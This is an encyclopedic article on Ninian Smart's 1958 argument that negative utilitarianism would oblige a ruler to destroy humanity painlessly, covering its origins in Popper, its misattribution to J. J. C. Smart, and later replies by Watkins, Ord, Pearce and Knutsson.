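# R. N. Smart on negative utilitarianism and the feelings of robots

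## Ninian Smart, his brother and the two papers

Roderick Ninian Smart (1927–2001) was a British scholar of religion who founded the first department of religious studies in the United Kingdom. Early in his career he wrote two philosophy papers, each about two pages long. In "Negative Utilitarianism" (*Mind*, 1958), he argued that a morality aimed only at reducing suffering would oblige a ruler to destroy the human race painlessly. In "Robots Incorporated" (*Analysis*, 1959), he replied to the philosopher Paul Ziff, who had claimed that robots cannot have feelings.

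Neither paper is part of the work that made Smart's name, and Lancaster University's *Obituary* (2001) does not mention either. Moral philosophers still cite the first, which contains the best-known objection to the idea that ethics is only about reducing suffering. It is also the usual source for the name of that idea. The second has received less attention, as one of several early replies in a debate about machines and minds. Smart became known as a scholar of religion, but he wrote both papers as a young philosopher not long out of Oxford, when he was teaching the philosophy of religion.

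### From army intelligence to religious studies

Smart became interested in the religions of Asia in the army. He served in the Intelligence Corps from 1945 to 1948 and learned Chinese, partly by reading Confucian texts. He had his first extended contact with Buddhism in Sri Lanka. He then went to Queen's College, Oxford, to read classics and philosophy. For the B.Phil., a graduate degree, he returned to religion and wrote what he later described as the first Oxford dissertation on the philosophy of religion after the Second World War. His early method was linguistic analysis, which approaches philosophical problems by studying closely how people use words.

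He taught in Wales from 1952 to 1955 and then spent a year at Yale, where he also studied Sanskrit and Pali, the language of the Buddhist scriptures. According to Who Was Who in Indology's *SMART, Ninian*, he was Lecturer in History and Philosophy of Religion at the University of London from 1956 to 1961. Both papers appeared in those years. In 1961 he moved to Birmingham as its first H. G. Wood Professor of Theology.

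The new University of Lancaster then brought him in as the outside assessor for its first appointment in religion, and he became the chief candidate himself. He took up the post on 1 October 1967. The university had decided that the holder could be "of any religion or none", which Wiebe (2001) calls a radical approach for the late 1960s. From 1976 Smart was also a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and for some years he spent six months on each campus.

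His first book, *Reasons and Faiths*, grew out of the Oxford dissertation and came out in the same year as the paper in *Mind*. In it he analysed what concepts such as revelation, faith and conversion mean in Christianity, Hinduism and Buddhism, without ruling on whether any of the beliefs are true. Students of religion know him best for a later scheme, in which he listed dimensions for studying and comparing traditions instead of defining religion. The dimensions were doctrinal, mythological, ethical, ritual, experiential and institutional, and in 1989 he added a material one, which includes buildings and images. The scheme does not require a god, so it fits Buddhism as well as Christianity.

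### Classical and negative utilitarianism

Utilitarians hold that the rightness of an action depends only on how it affects the well-being of everyone involved. Let H be the total happiness that follows from an action and S the total suffering. A classical utilitarian chooses the action with the greatest H − S, so a unit of happiness makes up for a unit of suffering, no matter who experiences each. A negative utilitarian chooses the action with the smallest S and gives H no weight of its own.

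Suppose a town can hold a festival that will produce 100 units of happiness and 5 units of suffering (some sprained ankles, some lost sleep), and nobody will suffer without it. A classical utilitarian would say the town should hold the festival, because its net value is 95. A negative utilitarian would say the town should cancel it, even if it produced a million units of happiness, because cancelling it causes no suffering. Negative utilitarians value happiness only as a means of reducing suffering, since contented people may suffer less or do more to relieve the suffering of others.

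Ninian Smart's elder brother, the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1920–2012), saw that negative utilitarianism needs a narrow definition of suffering to remain a distinct theory. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973) he insisted that "suffering" must mean misery involving actual pain, not mere unhappiness. His example was the founding of a university. People found universities partly for the happiness of understanding the world, but one could equally describe that happiness as the removal of the unhappiness of ignorance. If every gain in happiness also removes some unhappiness, negative and classical utilitarians no longer disagree about anything.

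Some philosophers use "negative utilitarianism" more loosely, for views that count happiness but give suffering more weight. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* ("Different versions of negative utilitarianism"), compared several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and found none a satisfactory basis for a theory of benevolence. In 1958, Ninian Smart criticized the strict view, which gives happiness no weight.

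### What Popper wrote

Smart took the idea from Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science. Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in New Zealand during the Second World War and thought of it as part of his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The book defends democracy and gradual reform against the political philosophies of Plato and Marx. It is not a treatise on ethics, and the remarks on suffering that Smart quoted are in two of its endnotes.

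In note 6 to chapter 5 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper (1945) listed what he took to be the most important principles of a humanitarian ethics. The first is tolerance towards all who are not themselves intolerant. The second is that all moral urgency comes from the urgency of suffering or pain, and he suggested replacing the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all", or "Minimize suffering" for short. The third is the fight against tyranny, by which he meant that laws and institutions should protect the other two principles, and that nobody should have to rely on the good will of the people in power. He thought "Minimize suffering" could be one of the fundamental principles of public policy, though not the only one. He also preferred it because the aim of maximising happiness seemed to him likely to produce a benevolent dictatorship.

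Popper made the moral argument in note 2 to chapter 9, where he denied that suffering and happiness are symmetrical. He wrote that a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make someone happier who is doing well anyway. He also objected to measuring pleasure and pain on a single scale, as classical utilitarians do, because this treats pain as a negative quantity of pleasure. He held that pleasure cannot morally outweigh pain, especially when the pleasure is one person's and the pain is another's. In his theory of science, scientists do better to aim at eliminating false theories than at establishing true ones. Similarly, he argued, ethics is clearer if we demand the elimination of suffering rather than the promotion of happiness.

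Popper seems to have been unsure how far anyone could argue for this. The web page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* quotes him, under the date 1952, as saying that the point is not one for rational argument. By the fourth edition, of 1962, he wrote only that rational argument could not completely decide it.

Popper's position comes very close to negative utilitarianism in some places. His claim about moral urgency is quite general, and his denial of symmetry is about ethics as a whole, not only government. But he had three basic principles rather than the single one of a negative utilitarian. He also wanted unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a famine, to be spread as equally as possible, and a theory based only on the total has no room for that demand. In another note to chapter 9 he imagined that a civil war might cause less total suffering than several more generations of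 capitalism. Someone who wanted only to minimize the total would have no reason to hesitate, but Popper asked whether even then one could condemn one generation to suffer for the sake of later ones.

The fairest reading is that Popper offered reformers a maxim, backed by a moral conviction, and never developed it into a complete theory of right action. Smart discussed the other two principles in his paper, but he tested the maxim by itself, as a basic principle. His example of a benevolent dictator who minimises suffering is somewhat ironic, since Popper had worried about benevolent dictators who maximise happiness.

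### Which Smart wrote what

J. J. C. Smart, known as Jack, was a much more prominent philosopher than his brother. The Australasian Association of Philosophy's *Professor JJC Smart* (2012), a notice of his death, describes him as hugely influential in Australasian philosophy and beyond. He also wrote on both subjects his brother addressed. He discussed the 1958 objection in his 1973 book, returned to it in 1989 in a chapter with the same title as his brother's paper, and published his own reply to Ziff on robots.

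A reader could easily attribute the 1958 paper to J. J. C. Smart too, and at least one reference work does. The Stafforini online bibliography lists "Negative utilitarianism" under his name, in *Mind*, volume 67, number 268, 1958, pages 542–543. Those are the details of Ninian Smart's paper, and the abstract below them, labelled as AI-generated, describes his argument, including the ruler with the weapon. The bibliography also correctly lists the 1989 chapter under J. J. C. Smart, so he appears to have written on the topic twice under the same title, thirty-one years apart.

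The attribution is wrong. The text in *Mind* is signed "R. N. Smart, University of London". R. N. are Ninian Smart's initials (Roderick Ninian), and he was teaching in London in 1958. J. J. C. Smart's own testimony is also strong evidence. In 1973 he credited the argument to "my brother, R. N. Smart", with a footnote giving the volume and pages of *Mind*. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, J. J. C. Smart (1989) wrote of "my brother Ninian Smart". The PhilArchive record of the 1989 chapter lists the earlier work separately, under R. N. Smart.

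Nobody has documented how the mistake arose, but several causes are likely. The most obvious is that the two papers share a title. J. J. C. Smart was also the Smart people associated with utilitarianism. J. J. C. Smart (1956) discussed the distinction between "extreme" and "restricted" utilitarians two years before his brother's paper, and in 1961 he published an outline of utilitarian ethics. D. P. Dryer's review *Utilitarianism, For and Against* identifies J. J. C. Smart's half of the 1973 book as a slightly revised version of that outline. The younger brother's signature may also have contributed. Readers of books on religion know him as Ninian, and a philosopher who sees "R. N. Smart" in a footnote may never connect the initials with him. Catalogues can also get initials wrong, and one online record of the 1989 chapter prints the elder brother's as "J C C".

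The robot papers invite the same confusion, because the brothers' replies to Ziff appeared one after the other in the April 1959 number of *Analysis* (volume 19). J. J. C. Smart's "Professor Ziff on Robots" is on pages 117–118 and Ninian Smart's "Robots Incorporated" is on pages 119–120. Online records often date both to 1958, when the volume began. In the same month, the elder brother published "Sensations and Brain Processes" (1959), the paper philosophers of mind know him best for, so a reader who saw the name Smart in a discussion of machines and feelings had good reason to think of him first. Okamoto (2018) revisited the exchange in a Japanese article with the English title "'The Feeling of Robots' debate: Paul Ziff vs. J.J.C. Smart", which is accurate but leaves out Ninian.

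### Who named negative utilitarianism

Many writers credit Ninian Smart with both the term "negative utilitarianism" and the objection. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2013) says that Smart "christened" the principle in his reply to Popper. The page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* instead says that Popper coined the term, citing note 6 of chapter 5.

That note does not support the claim. Popper writes there of "the utilitarian formula" and of a formula to replace it, and in the note to chapter 9 he speaks of stating moral demands "negatively", but neither note contains the phrase "negative utilitarianism". Smart uses the phrase in his title and in his first paragraph, where he shortens it to NU. He does not say that the term is new, and an earlier critic of Popper may have used it in print or in conversation. Still, the common statement that Smart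 coined it is probably right, since no earlier use is known. The theory itself owes at least as much to him as to Popper. J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1989 that his brother had "extracted" it from some remarks in Popper's book, and he thought that a charitable reader should not attribute it to Popper at all.

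## The 1958 argument and the first replies

Smart opens *Negative Utilitarianism* by quoting Popper's formulas, and in his third sentence he turns to a counterexample. He admits that it is fanciful, though "unfortunately much less so" than it might once have seemed. He was presumably thinking of the hydrogen bomb.

### The weapon

The argument takes up two short paragraphs. Its steps are:

1. A ruler controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly.
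2. Whatever day the ruler chooses, the people alive on that day would certainly suffer something before they died naturally.
3. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering.
4. So, if negative utilitarianism is true, the ruler has a duty to use it.
5. But using it would be wicked.
6. So negative utilitarianism is false.

Smart leaves the last step to the reader, though near the end of the paper he complains that the theory allows "certain absurd and even wicked moral judgments".

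The weapon has to kill everyone instantly and painlessly so that the killing causes no fear or pain and leaves nobody to mourn. One could object that people would suffer terribly if they knew the ruler was preparing the attack. In *Benevolens vastator mundi*, a Greek article on Smart's argument, Dimakopoulos (2021) answers that a single person might plan it in secret, so that only the planner would suffer from the thought of it. In Smart's version, the ruler already has the weapon and only has to decide whether to use it.

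R. N. Smart's argument does not need a premise about future generations. Even if everyone had already decided not to have children, the people now alive would still suffer toothaches and illnesses, and that is enough for the second step. Counting future people only increases the suffering that the weapon would prevent. J. J. C. Smart included future people when he restated the argument in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams. He wrote that the exploder would prevent "infinite future misery". That is too strong by his own account, since he remarks a few pages later that all sentient life on earth will eventually die out.

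A negative utilitarian must choose the act that leaves the least suffering, so it matters whether the ruler has a better option than using the weapon, such as curing diseases or preventing wars. If only human suffering counts, no option is better, because the weapon leaves no suffering and any policy that leaves people alive leaves some. Smart suggests that the exploder would also be the saviour of the animals, but the weapon he describes kills only humans. Knutsson (2017), in the fullest recent study of the argument, points out that without humans there would be room for more suffering wild animals and nobody to help them. For a negative utilitarian who counts animals, Smart's conclusion follows more securely if the weapon kills them too.

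Smart expects readers to agree that using the weapon would be wicked and does not argue for the claim. Nearly all of them do agree, though perhaps for different reasons. Smart suggests that a utilitarian could point to the enjoyment and happiness in many of the lives destroyed, and he pursues this explanation. Another is that most people do not want to die and nobody has the right to decide this for them. Dimakopoulos collects later objections of both kinds. If the wrong lies in the lost happiness, a utilitarian can repair the theory by counting happiness. That is not enough if the wrong lies in killing people against their will, because a classical utilitarian has no basic rule against killing either.

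### Weighing happiness against suffering

Suppose that if the ruler does nothing, the world will contain another 100 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering. If the ruler uses the weapon, it will contain neither. A negative utilitarian would destroy the world because doing so reduces future suffering from 10 units to 0. A classical utilitarian would preserve it, since happiness would exceed suffering by 90 units.

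Now suppose the continuing world will hold 120 units of suffering and still 100 of happiness. The negative utilitarian compares 120 with 0 and destroys the world, as before. The classical utilitarian compares a net −20 with 0 and destroys it too. So classical utilitarians avoid Smart's conclusion only if they expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering.

J. J. C. Smart thought this a safe assumption. In a 1989 chapter that Knutsson quotes, he wrote that a classical utilitarian could be a benevolent world-exploder only if they were a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who believed that sentient beings are for the most part more miserable than happy. Knutsson objects that this condition is too strict. Happiness minus misery might come to +90 for the people now alive and −200 for their descendants, a total of −110, and a classical utilitarian would then have to destroy a world of happy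 people. Unlike Ninian Smart's case against negative utilitarianism, a classical utilitarian's defence depends on a forecast about later generations.

Smart calls the rival theory "positive utilitarianism" and sums it up as "Maximise happiness". Someone who took this literally would choose differently in the second example. Counting only happiness, they would compare 100 with 0 and preserve the world, however much suffering it contained. Smart probably did not intend this, and his slogan is best read as shorthand for the classical view. But he does argue that someone who aims at happiness will already care about most suffering. A happy man does not suffer much less under torture than anyone else, so promoting happiness does little to reduce that kind of pain. But a tortured person, especially a child, may well be less happy later, which gives someone who wants to promote happiness a reason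 to prevent torture.

In a footnote, he also considers a reason for preserving the world that does not depend on happiness. Conscious experience is perhaps so remarkable in itself that it would be wrong to deprive the unborn of the chance to "drink the daylight", a phrase he takes from South Sea Pidgin. He says this thought is harder to fit into a utilitarian pattern and that "the metaphysics of this feeling are odd", presumably because the unborn will never exist if the ruler uses the weapon, so it is hard to say whom the ruler has deprived. Still, this is the only reason in the paper that could count against destroying the world that contains 120 units of suffering.

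J. J. C. Smart counted the unborn without any such metaphysics. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, although he did not know how to argue with someone who disagreed. He also imagined Adam and Eve deciding whether to have a child. If their descendants would be happy and continue without limit, they are choosing between the end of the human race and happiness that grows with every generation. On this view, the ruler would destroy the happiness of all future people as well as everyone now alive.

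### Murder, abortion and toothache

Smart next applies the same reasoning to individual killings. A painless murder would benefit the victim by sparing them future suffering. He considers three replies a negative utilitarian might give: the victim's family would grieve, they might lose the person who supports them, and a society without a rule against murder would become chaotic and miserable.

His answer on grief is that mourning out of sympathy for the victim would be irrational, because someone who really believed the theory would be glad that the victim's suffering was over. This is weak as it stands, because irrational grief is still suffering and a negative utilitarian has to count it. Toby Ord gives a better answer in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. If a person's mother were not killed now, he argues, she would die later, and her family would then grieve almost as much. The killing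 mostly changes when they grieve, while it removes all the suffering she would have had in between, including her own grief for relatives who died before her.

Smart replies to the objections about loss of support and the danger of chaos by saying that the killing could be controlled. He suggests that parents might painlessly kill unwanted children as people dispose of unwanted kittens, provided this did not upset the balance of the population, and that the state could license killing. A negative utilitarian would therefore have reason to oppose disorderly murder, but not murder as such.

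Smart adds that abortion would also be right if doctors could find a harmless method. This is his least persuasive example today, since many people who reject negative utilitarianism think that abortion is often permissible. But because every child will suffer something, a negative utilitarian would have to favour ending every pregnancy, whether or not the parents wanted the child, unless the effects on other people outweighed the suffering prevented.

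Finally, Smart drops the assumption that the killing is painless. The toothache and illness that await a man will usually far outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back". Likewise, the ruler's weapon need only cause less pain than it prevents. In the example above, using a weapon that caused 9 units of suffering would still be better than letting the world continue with 10.

Fricke accepts these results and asks whether a negative utilitarian could avoid them by changing the theory. He writes that the strict view is useless as a general account of benevolence, because it implies that people ought to thank their murderers and curse those who save their lives. His alternative lets a person's happiness compensate for that person's own suffering, but never for anyone else's. The first aim is to minimise uncompensated suffering, which exists only where people would judge the whole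 of their remaining lives not worth living. If several options do this equally well, one chooses the option with the most happiness.

This repair deals with the first version of the two-world example, as long as each person has more happiness than suffering ahead. There is then no uncompensated suffering, so the ruler has no reason to use the weapon. But suppose one more person will have 1 unit of happiness and 4 of suffering, leaving 3 units uncompensated. A ruler who could end that life alone would have to do so, and Fricke notes that people using common sense might also consider euthanasia in such a case. But Smart's weapon cannot single anyone out, so if the ruler had no other way to prevent those 3 units, the theory would require killing everybody. Fricke acknowledges that his version would require people to kill happy beings if nothing else could prevent uncompensated suffering.

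### Whether the argument applies to Popper

Smart allows that the theory has some advantages as a conservative political principle, because people agree more readily about evils than goods. He concedes that his example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper, because Popper has two other principles, which Smart shortens to "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". A ruler who killed everyone would presumably violate one or both.

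Smart first answers that the extra principles are not basic. We can justify them by their results, since even a benevolent tyranny leads to misery in the long run. But when the ruler uses the weapon there is no long run, so this reason for resisting tyranny no longer applies. He also answers that even if all three principles are basic, they conflict in this case, and anyone who takes reducing suffering seriously should let it override the others.

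Popper gives Smart some support for the first answer, since he saw the fight against tyranny as a means of protecting the other two principles. But one of those principles is tolerance, and Smart never shows that the duty to tolerate others depends only on the suffering that intolerance causes. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, wrote in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* that it is hard to see how anyone could deduce Popper's other principles from negative utilitarianism, because a negative utilitarian should approve of a "tyrannical but benevolent world exploder". He concluded that Popper was probably not a utilitarian at all. Ninian had used the same example to show that the ban on tyranny would lapse, but J. J. C. used it to show that the ban must have some other basis.

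The second answer assumes what Smart needs to prove. Holding three basic principles means denying that one of them always overrides the others. Popper did not rank the principles or say what to do when they conflict. That is a real gap, but nothing he wrote commits him to filling it as Smart does.

Popper replied to Smart in an addendum to *The Open Society*, which the online reading guide *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013) dates to 1962. According to Ord's summary in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Popper supposed that Smart's conclusion would follow if "Minimize suffering" were a criterion of right action, but said he had never meant it as one. It was one of three rules of thumb, and he intended it for public policy, not individual conduct. In the addendum, Popper attacks relativism and argues that we can look for the truth without a criterion of truth. He also denies that there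 are moral authorities, such as a special faculty of intuition, or that moral discussion needs them. It would therefore have been strange for him to offer "Minimize suffering" as a final test of right and wrong.

Limiting the principle to public policy does not help Popper much, because Smart's agent is a ruler. Describing it as a rule of thumb helps more, since rules of thumb have exceptions and a choice about destroying humanity is a plausible one. Popper also did not deny that happiness is valuable. In a passage that *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* quotes, he proposed that governments should fight avoidable misery and leave increasing happiness mainly to private initiative.

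In his 1989 chapter *Negative Utilitarianism*, J. J. C. Smart argues for a charitable reading of Popper, partly because of Popper's other two principles, which Smart's brother had also noted. He adds that if Popper had been a negative utilitarian he would have been a "singularly muddle headed one". The charitable reading seems right. The world-exploder argument is a serious objection to a theory with one basic principle, but Popper had three, so it shows only that he owed his readers some account of what to do when his principles conflict.

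J. J. C. Smart also thought Popper's maxim was good advice. He wrote in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* that it has a good deal to recommend it as a "subordinate rule of thumb", because we can usually do most for other people by removing their miseries. To illustrate his brother's point about agreement, he wrote that Bentham and Mill might disagree about whether poetry is better than pushpin, a children's game, but both would prefer an occasional visit to the dentist to chronic toothache. The 1989 chapter treats the urgency of suffering in the same way, according to an AI-generated summary of *Negative Utilitarianism* in the Stafforini bibliography. A classical utilitarian can accept all of this, because someone who follows the rule to produce the best balance of happiness over suffering will drop it when it does not do so, and would not follow it as far as destroying the world.

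### An earlier version and the first replies

Smart was not the first to make the argument. Knutsson traces it to *Fyra dygder* ("Four virtues"), a book that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius published in 1955. Hedenius raised it against his own theory, in which no amount of good can make up for certain evils. That theory is less extreme than negative utilitarianism because it allows happiness to outweigh lesser evils, such as a toothache. It leads to the same conclusion only if the future will contain some of the evils that nothing can outweigh, which is a modest assumption. Dimakopoulos calls Hedenius's version less developed and credits Smart with the first complete one. Smart cites only Popper, and nothing in his paper suggests that he knew of Hedenius.

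The first extended discussion in English was *Symposium: Negative Utilitarianism* (Acton and Watkins, 1963), held at the Aristotelian Society, a philosophical society in London. John Watkins was a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics. Both speakers rejected the theory that Smart had described. An AI-generated summary of the symposium mentions a distinction between inflicting harm and relieving existing suffering. Someone could use this distinction to keep much of Popper's conviction and avoid Smart's conclusion. They could hold that we have an urgent duty to help people in pain, and that killing them all is not a way of helping. The duty would then no longer be simply to minimize total suffering.

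Dimakopoulos also cites the symposium for the objection that the ruler's choice is all or nothing, although most people would much rather reduce suffering and keep the human race. That is true of most people, but the objection does not help a negative utilitarian, who must prefer no suffering to a little.

Watkins replied that even if the weapon killed every human and animal, a single surviving amoeba might be enough for life to evolve again, perhaps into forms that suffered more than we do. To be safe, the exploder would have to remove every possibility of life, which is beyond anyone's power.

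Let S be the suffering that the weapon prevents, p the probability that its use leads to new suffering creatures that would not otherwise have existed, and R the amount they would suffer. A negative utilitarian who goes by expected results should use the weapon only if p × R is smaller than S. If S is 10 and p is one in a thousand, R would have to exceed 10,000 for the expected new suffering to outweigh the suffering prevented. R could plausibly be that large, since evolution might have hundreds of millions of years to produce new animals. Watkins may therefore be right that a prudent negative utilitarian would not use the weapon.

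Even so, the reply does not meet Smart's objection. Most people think it would be wicked to destroy humanity even if life could never return, and a ruler who held back only because life might evolve again from the amoeba would have misunderstood why it was wrong. Watkins's reply also no longer applies if the ruler's weapon works like the asteroid that the philosopher Roger Crisp imagines in *Pessimism about the Future*, which kills all sentient life and releases gases that prevent it from ever evolving again.

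J. J. C. Smart defended his brother against Watkins in the 1989 chapter. Dimakopoulos finds the defence unconvincing, because there might be life elsewhere in the universe that the weapon could not reach. But creatures on other planets would suffer whether or not the ruler acted, so their suffering does not affect the comparison unless human beings would one day have helped or harmed them.

J. J. C. Smart agreed with his brother about negative utilitarianism but had a different view of what a counterexample can prove. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* he assumed that ultimate moral principles express attitudes and that nobody can prove them. He therefore wrote only that the theory's "very curious consequences" would put most people off, and he allowed that someone might find the principle attractive enough to accept it anyway. According to the summary of *Negative Utilitarianism*, he argued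 in 1989 that moral principles are not like scientific hypotheses, which a single bad result can refute. He had his own reason to say this, since critics had long used unwelcome examples against classical utilitarianism too. If he was right, a negative utilitarian who accepts that the ruler should use the weapon has made no logical mistake. The strength of Ninian Smart's argument then depends on how firmly the reader believes the act is wicked, and most readers believe it very firmly.

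A. D. M. Walker returned to the subject in another paper called *Negative Utilitarianism*, published in *Mind* in 1974. Fricke cites him as an example of a philosopher drawn to the theory by its modest demands. Critics often complain that classical utilitarianism is too demanding, because there is always someone you could make happier. A negative utilitarian has no duty to make contented people happier. But the theory is more demanding than this suggests, because there is so much suffering that anyone who tried to minimise it would have little time for anything else. And if Smart was right about murder and the weapon, the remaining duties would not always be mild.

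## The argument in suffering-focused ethics and the debate on s-risks

Smart's argument found a new audience in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Some of them favor suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. In 2013 Toby Ord wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* for friends in the movement who called themselves negative utilitarians, hoping to talk them out of it.

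Ord repeats Smart's argument and, like Smart, extends it to painful methods. He writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means". Ord thinks most of us want humanity to continue because there is something good about that, and a negative utilitarian cannot give that reason. He also applies the argument to health policy. If every life counts as a net loss, the best healthcare system will usually be the one that saves the fewest lives.

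Ord wrote that he knew of no mainstream philosopher who had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) replied with a list of academics who had defended it or something close to it. One was John Watkins, who called himself only "sort of negative utilitarian" in the 1963 symposium. Several of the others also held milder views than the one Smart attacked, so it matters which of these views Smart's argument applies to.

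### Ending the world to prevent a pinprick

Smart's example is set in the actual world, and a reader who thinks about its worst illnesses and wars may feel some sympathy for the ruler. David Pearce, himself a negative utilitarian, described a harder case in BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005), in which the only unpleasant experience that would ever occur is a single pinprick. A strict negative utilitarian has to say that it would be better if life had never arisen, and that a ruler with Smart's weapon should end a nearly perfect world to prevent the pinprick.

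Pearce considers several replies. One is that a pinprick hurts but does not involve suffering, so it does not count. He finds this ad hoc, because somebody would have to say where mild pain ends and suffering begins, and the fate of the world would depend on where they drew the line. Another is that talk of pinpricks trivialises the subject, when some 800,000 people kill themselves every year. Pearce allows that this may be true, but doubts that it makes the theory more coherent.

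A negative utilitarian could also accept the result and distrust the intuition against it. Natural selection shaped our moral feelings to spread our genes, so we should expect to feel strongly that life must go on, whether or not it should. But natural selection also gave us our horror of pain, and a negative utilitarian who dismisses intuitions because of their origin may have trouble defending that horror. Pearce himself thinks almost everybody would take the pinprick case as a refutation of the strict theory. For this reason, *Against negative utilitarianism*, a 2021 post on an effective altruism forum, gives the strict view only a few lines, calling it "trivially false" and adding that few people believe it.

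Ord also gives a pinprick example, but nobody dies in it. Someone in a utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, and the only way to prevent this is to reduce everyone to a life whose mild pleasures are muzak and potatoes. Ord is criticizing a theory that counts happiness but never lets it outweigh any suffering. His example shows that such a theory has problems even when nobody is killed, since a rule against killing would stop Smart's ruler but would still allow everyone in the utopia to be reduced to that life.

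Pearce also points out that a pinprick can be just as decisive for a classical utilitarian. If all the pleasures and pains in the world exactly balanced, one more pinprick would make the total negative, and a classical utilitarian with the power to end the world would have to do so.

### Killing everyone and replacing them

Simon Knutsson developed this kind of reply most fully. Many people who use Smart's argument are classical utilitarians, or sympathetic to classical utilitarianism, and Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, asks whether their own theory does any better. He collects five arguments from earlier writers, two against negative utilitarianism and three against classical utilitarianism, which he calls "traditional":

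- Elimination: this is Smart's argument, except that the victims may be either all humans or all sentient beings on Earth.
- Paradise with Suffering: the world has become a paradise but would still contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly. Knutsson takes this from Pearce.
- Traditional Utilitarian Elimination: if life continues, the future will contain more suffering than happiness. Classical utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly.
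- Suboptimal Earth: someone can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines, so that total well-being is at least slightly greater. Classical utilitarianism implies that this would be right.
- Suboptimal Paradise: the world is a paradise with no suffering at all, but someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. Classical utilitarianism implies that this would be right too.

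The idea of replacement dates back to at least 1984, when Dale Jamieson wrote, in a passage Knutsson quotes, that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of it. In Jamieson's version, a utilitarian cannot object to someone painlessly killing everyone now alive and replacing them with equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived. If the new people would be happier, and no other option is better still, the theory requires the killing. Knutsson notes that philosophers have barely mentioned this argument since 1984 but have continued to cite Smart's.

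The replacement argument also strengthens Knutsson's answer to J. J. C. Smart's claim that a classical utilitarian world-exploder would have to be a pessimist like Schopenhauer. Knutsson's objection about unhappy descendants still depends on a pessimistic forecast. Under the replacement argument, a classical utilitarian could expect humanity to have a happy future and still be required to kill everyone, if the beings who replaced them would be happier.

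Consider again the world that will contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Suppose the ruler could also kill everyone and replace them with beings who will have 1,000 units of happiness and 50 of suffering.

| The ruler's choice | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 100 | 10 | +90 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 1,000 | 50 | +950 |
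| Kill everyone without replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the only options are to leave people alive or to kill and replace them, a classical utilitarian would replace them, since +950 is better than +90. A negative utilitarian would leave them alive, because 10 units of suffering are better than 50. But if all three options are open, the negative utilitarian would kill everyone without replacing them. The classical utilitarian would still kill and replace them, so neither would spare the people alive now.

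Knutsson then considers whether the killing that classical utilitarianism would require is less objectionable. One suggestion is that classical utilitarianism requires killing everyone in fewer situations. He replies that this means little until someone explains how to count possible situations. Another suggestion is that replacement might be a kind of progress. The Swedish classical utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of a future in which wiser and happier beings succeed us, and imagined a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". This assumes that robots can have feelings, which Smart discussed in his other paper. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind. Either way, a negative utilitarian can answer by describing the horrors that a long future might contain.

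Knutsson finds the classical utilitarian's killings worse. He argues that killing to prevent something bad is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when someone puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots a person who is about to commit a murder. Killing to create more happiness lacks this justification. This is true, but the examples are not much like Smart's case. We put down the animal for its own sake, because it has only pain ahead, and the police officer shoots an attacker. Smart's ruler would kill billions of people who have attacked nobody, most of whom want to go on living.

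Knutsson also defends the more radical claim that there is no positive well-being. When he considers his experiences carefully, he cannot find one that he would call better than neutral. Even at moments of great accomplishment, he mainly felt relief. If this were true of everyone, the weapon would take nothing good from its victims. He accepts that others will disagree, and he is unsure what more he could say to them.

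He concludes only that arguments of this kind give no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism, and that anyone who wants to reject the negative theory in favour of the classical one needs a different argument or a more detailed comparison. He does not claim to have shown that negative utilitarianism is true, or that it would be right to kill everyone.

That seems right for someone choosing between the two theories in general, though not for every case. Smart's ruler has a weapon but no happier beings to replace us with. A classical utilitarian in that position who expects a happy future would spare us, but a negative utilitarian would not. Suboptimal Paradise is also a problem for the negative theory, because if neither the paradise nor its replacement contains any suffering, a negative utilitarian has no reason to object to the killing or to do it.

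More importantly, Knutsson's reply works only against people who are attracted to classical utilitarianism or something like it. Someone who thinks both rulers act wickedly can conclude that both theories are wrong. Ninian Smart argued that negative utilitarianism has a wicked consequence, and showing that a rival theory has one too does not answer his argument.

### Which views the argument reaches

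Ord calls the view that Smart attacked "absolute" negative utilitarianism and distinguishes three milder forms. In the mildest, both happiness and suffering count, but suffering counts more. If it counts w times as much, leaving everyone alive in the example has a value of 100 − 10w, and an empty world has a value of 0. The ruler should therefore spare the world if w is less than 10 and use the weapon if w is greater than 10. The two options are equally good if w is exactly 10.

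So a moderate weight is enough to avoid Smart's conclusion, at least if the world contains enough happiness. But putting everything on one scale, as economists do, does not protect anyone from replacement. The replacement world has a value of 1,000 − 50w, which is better than leaving everyone alive if w is less than 22.5, and better than an empty world if w is less than 20. If the ruler has all three options, leaving people alive is not the best one at any value of w. The ruler should replace them if w is below 20, and kill them without replacement if w is above 20.

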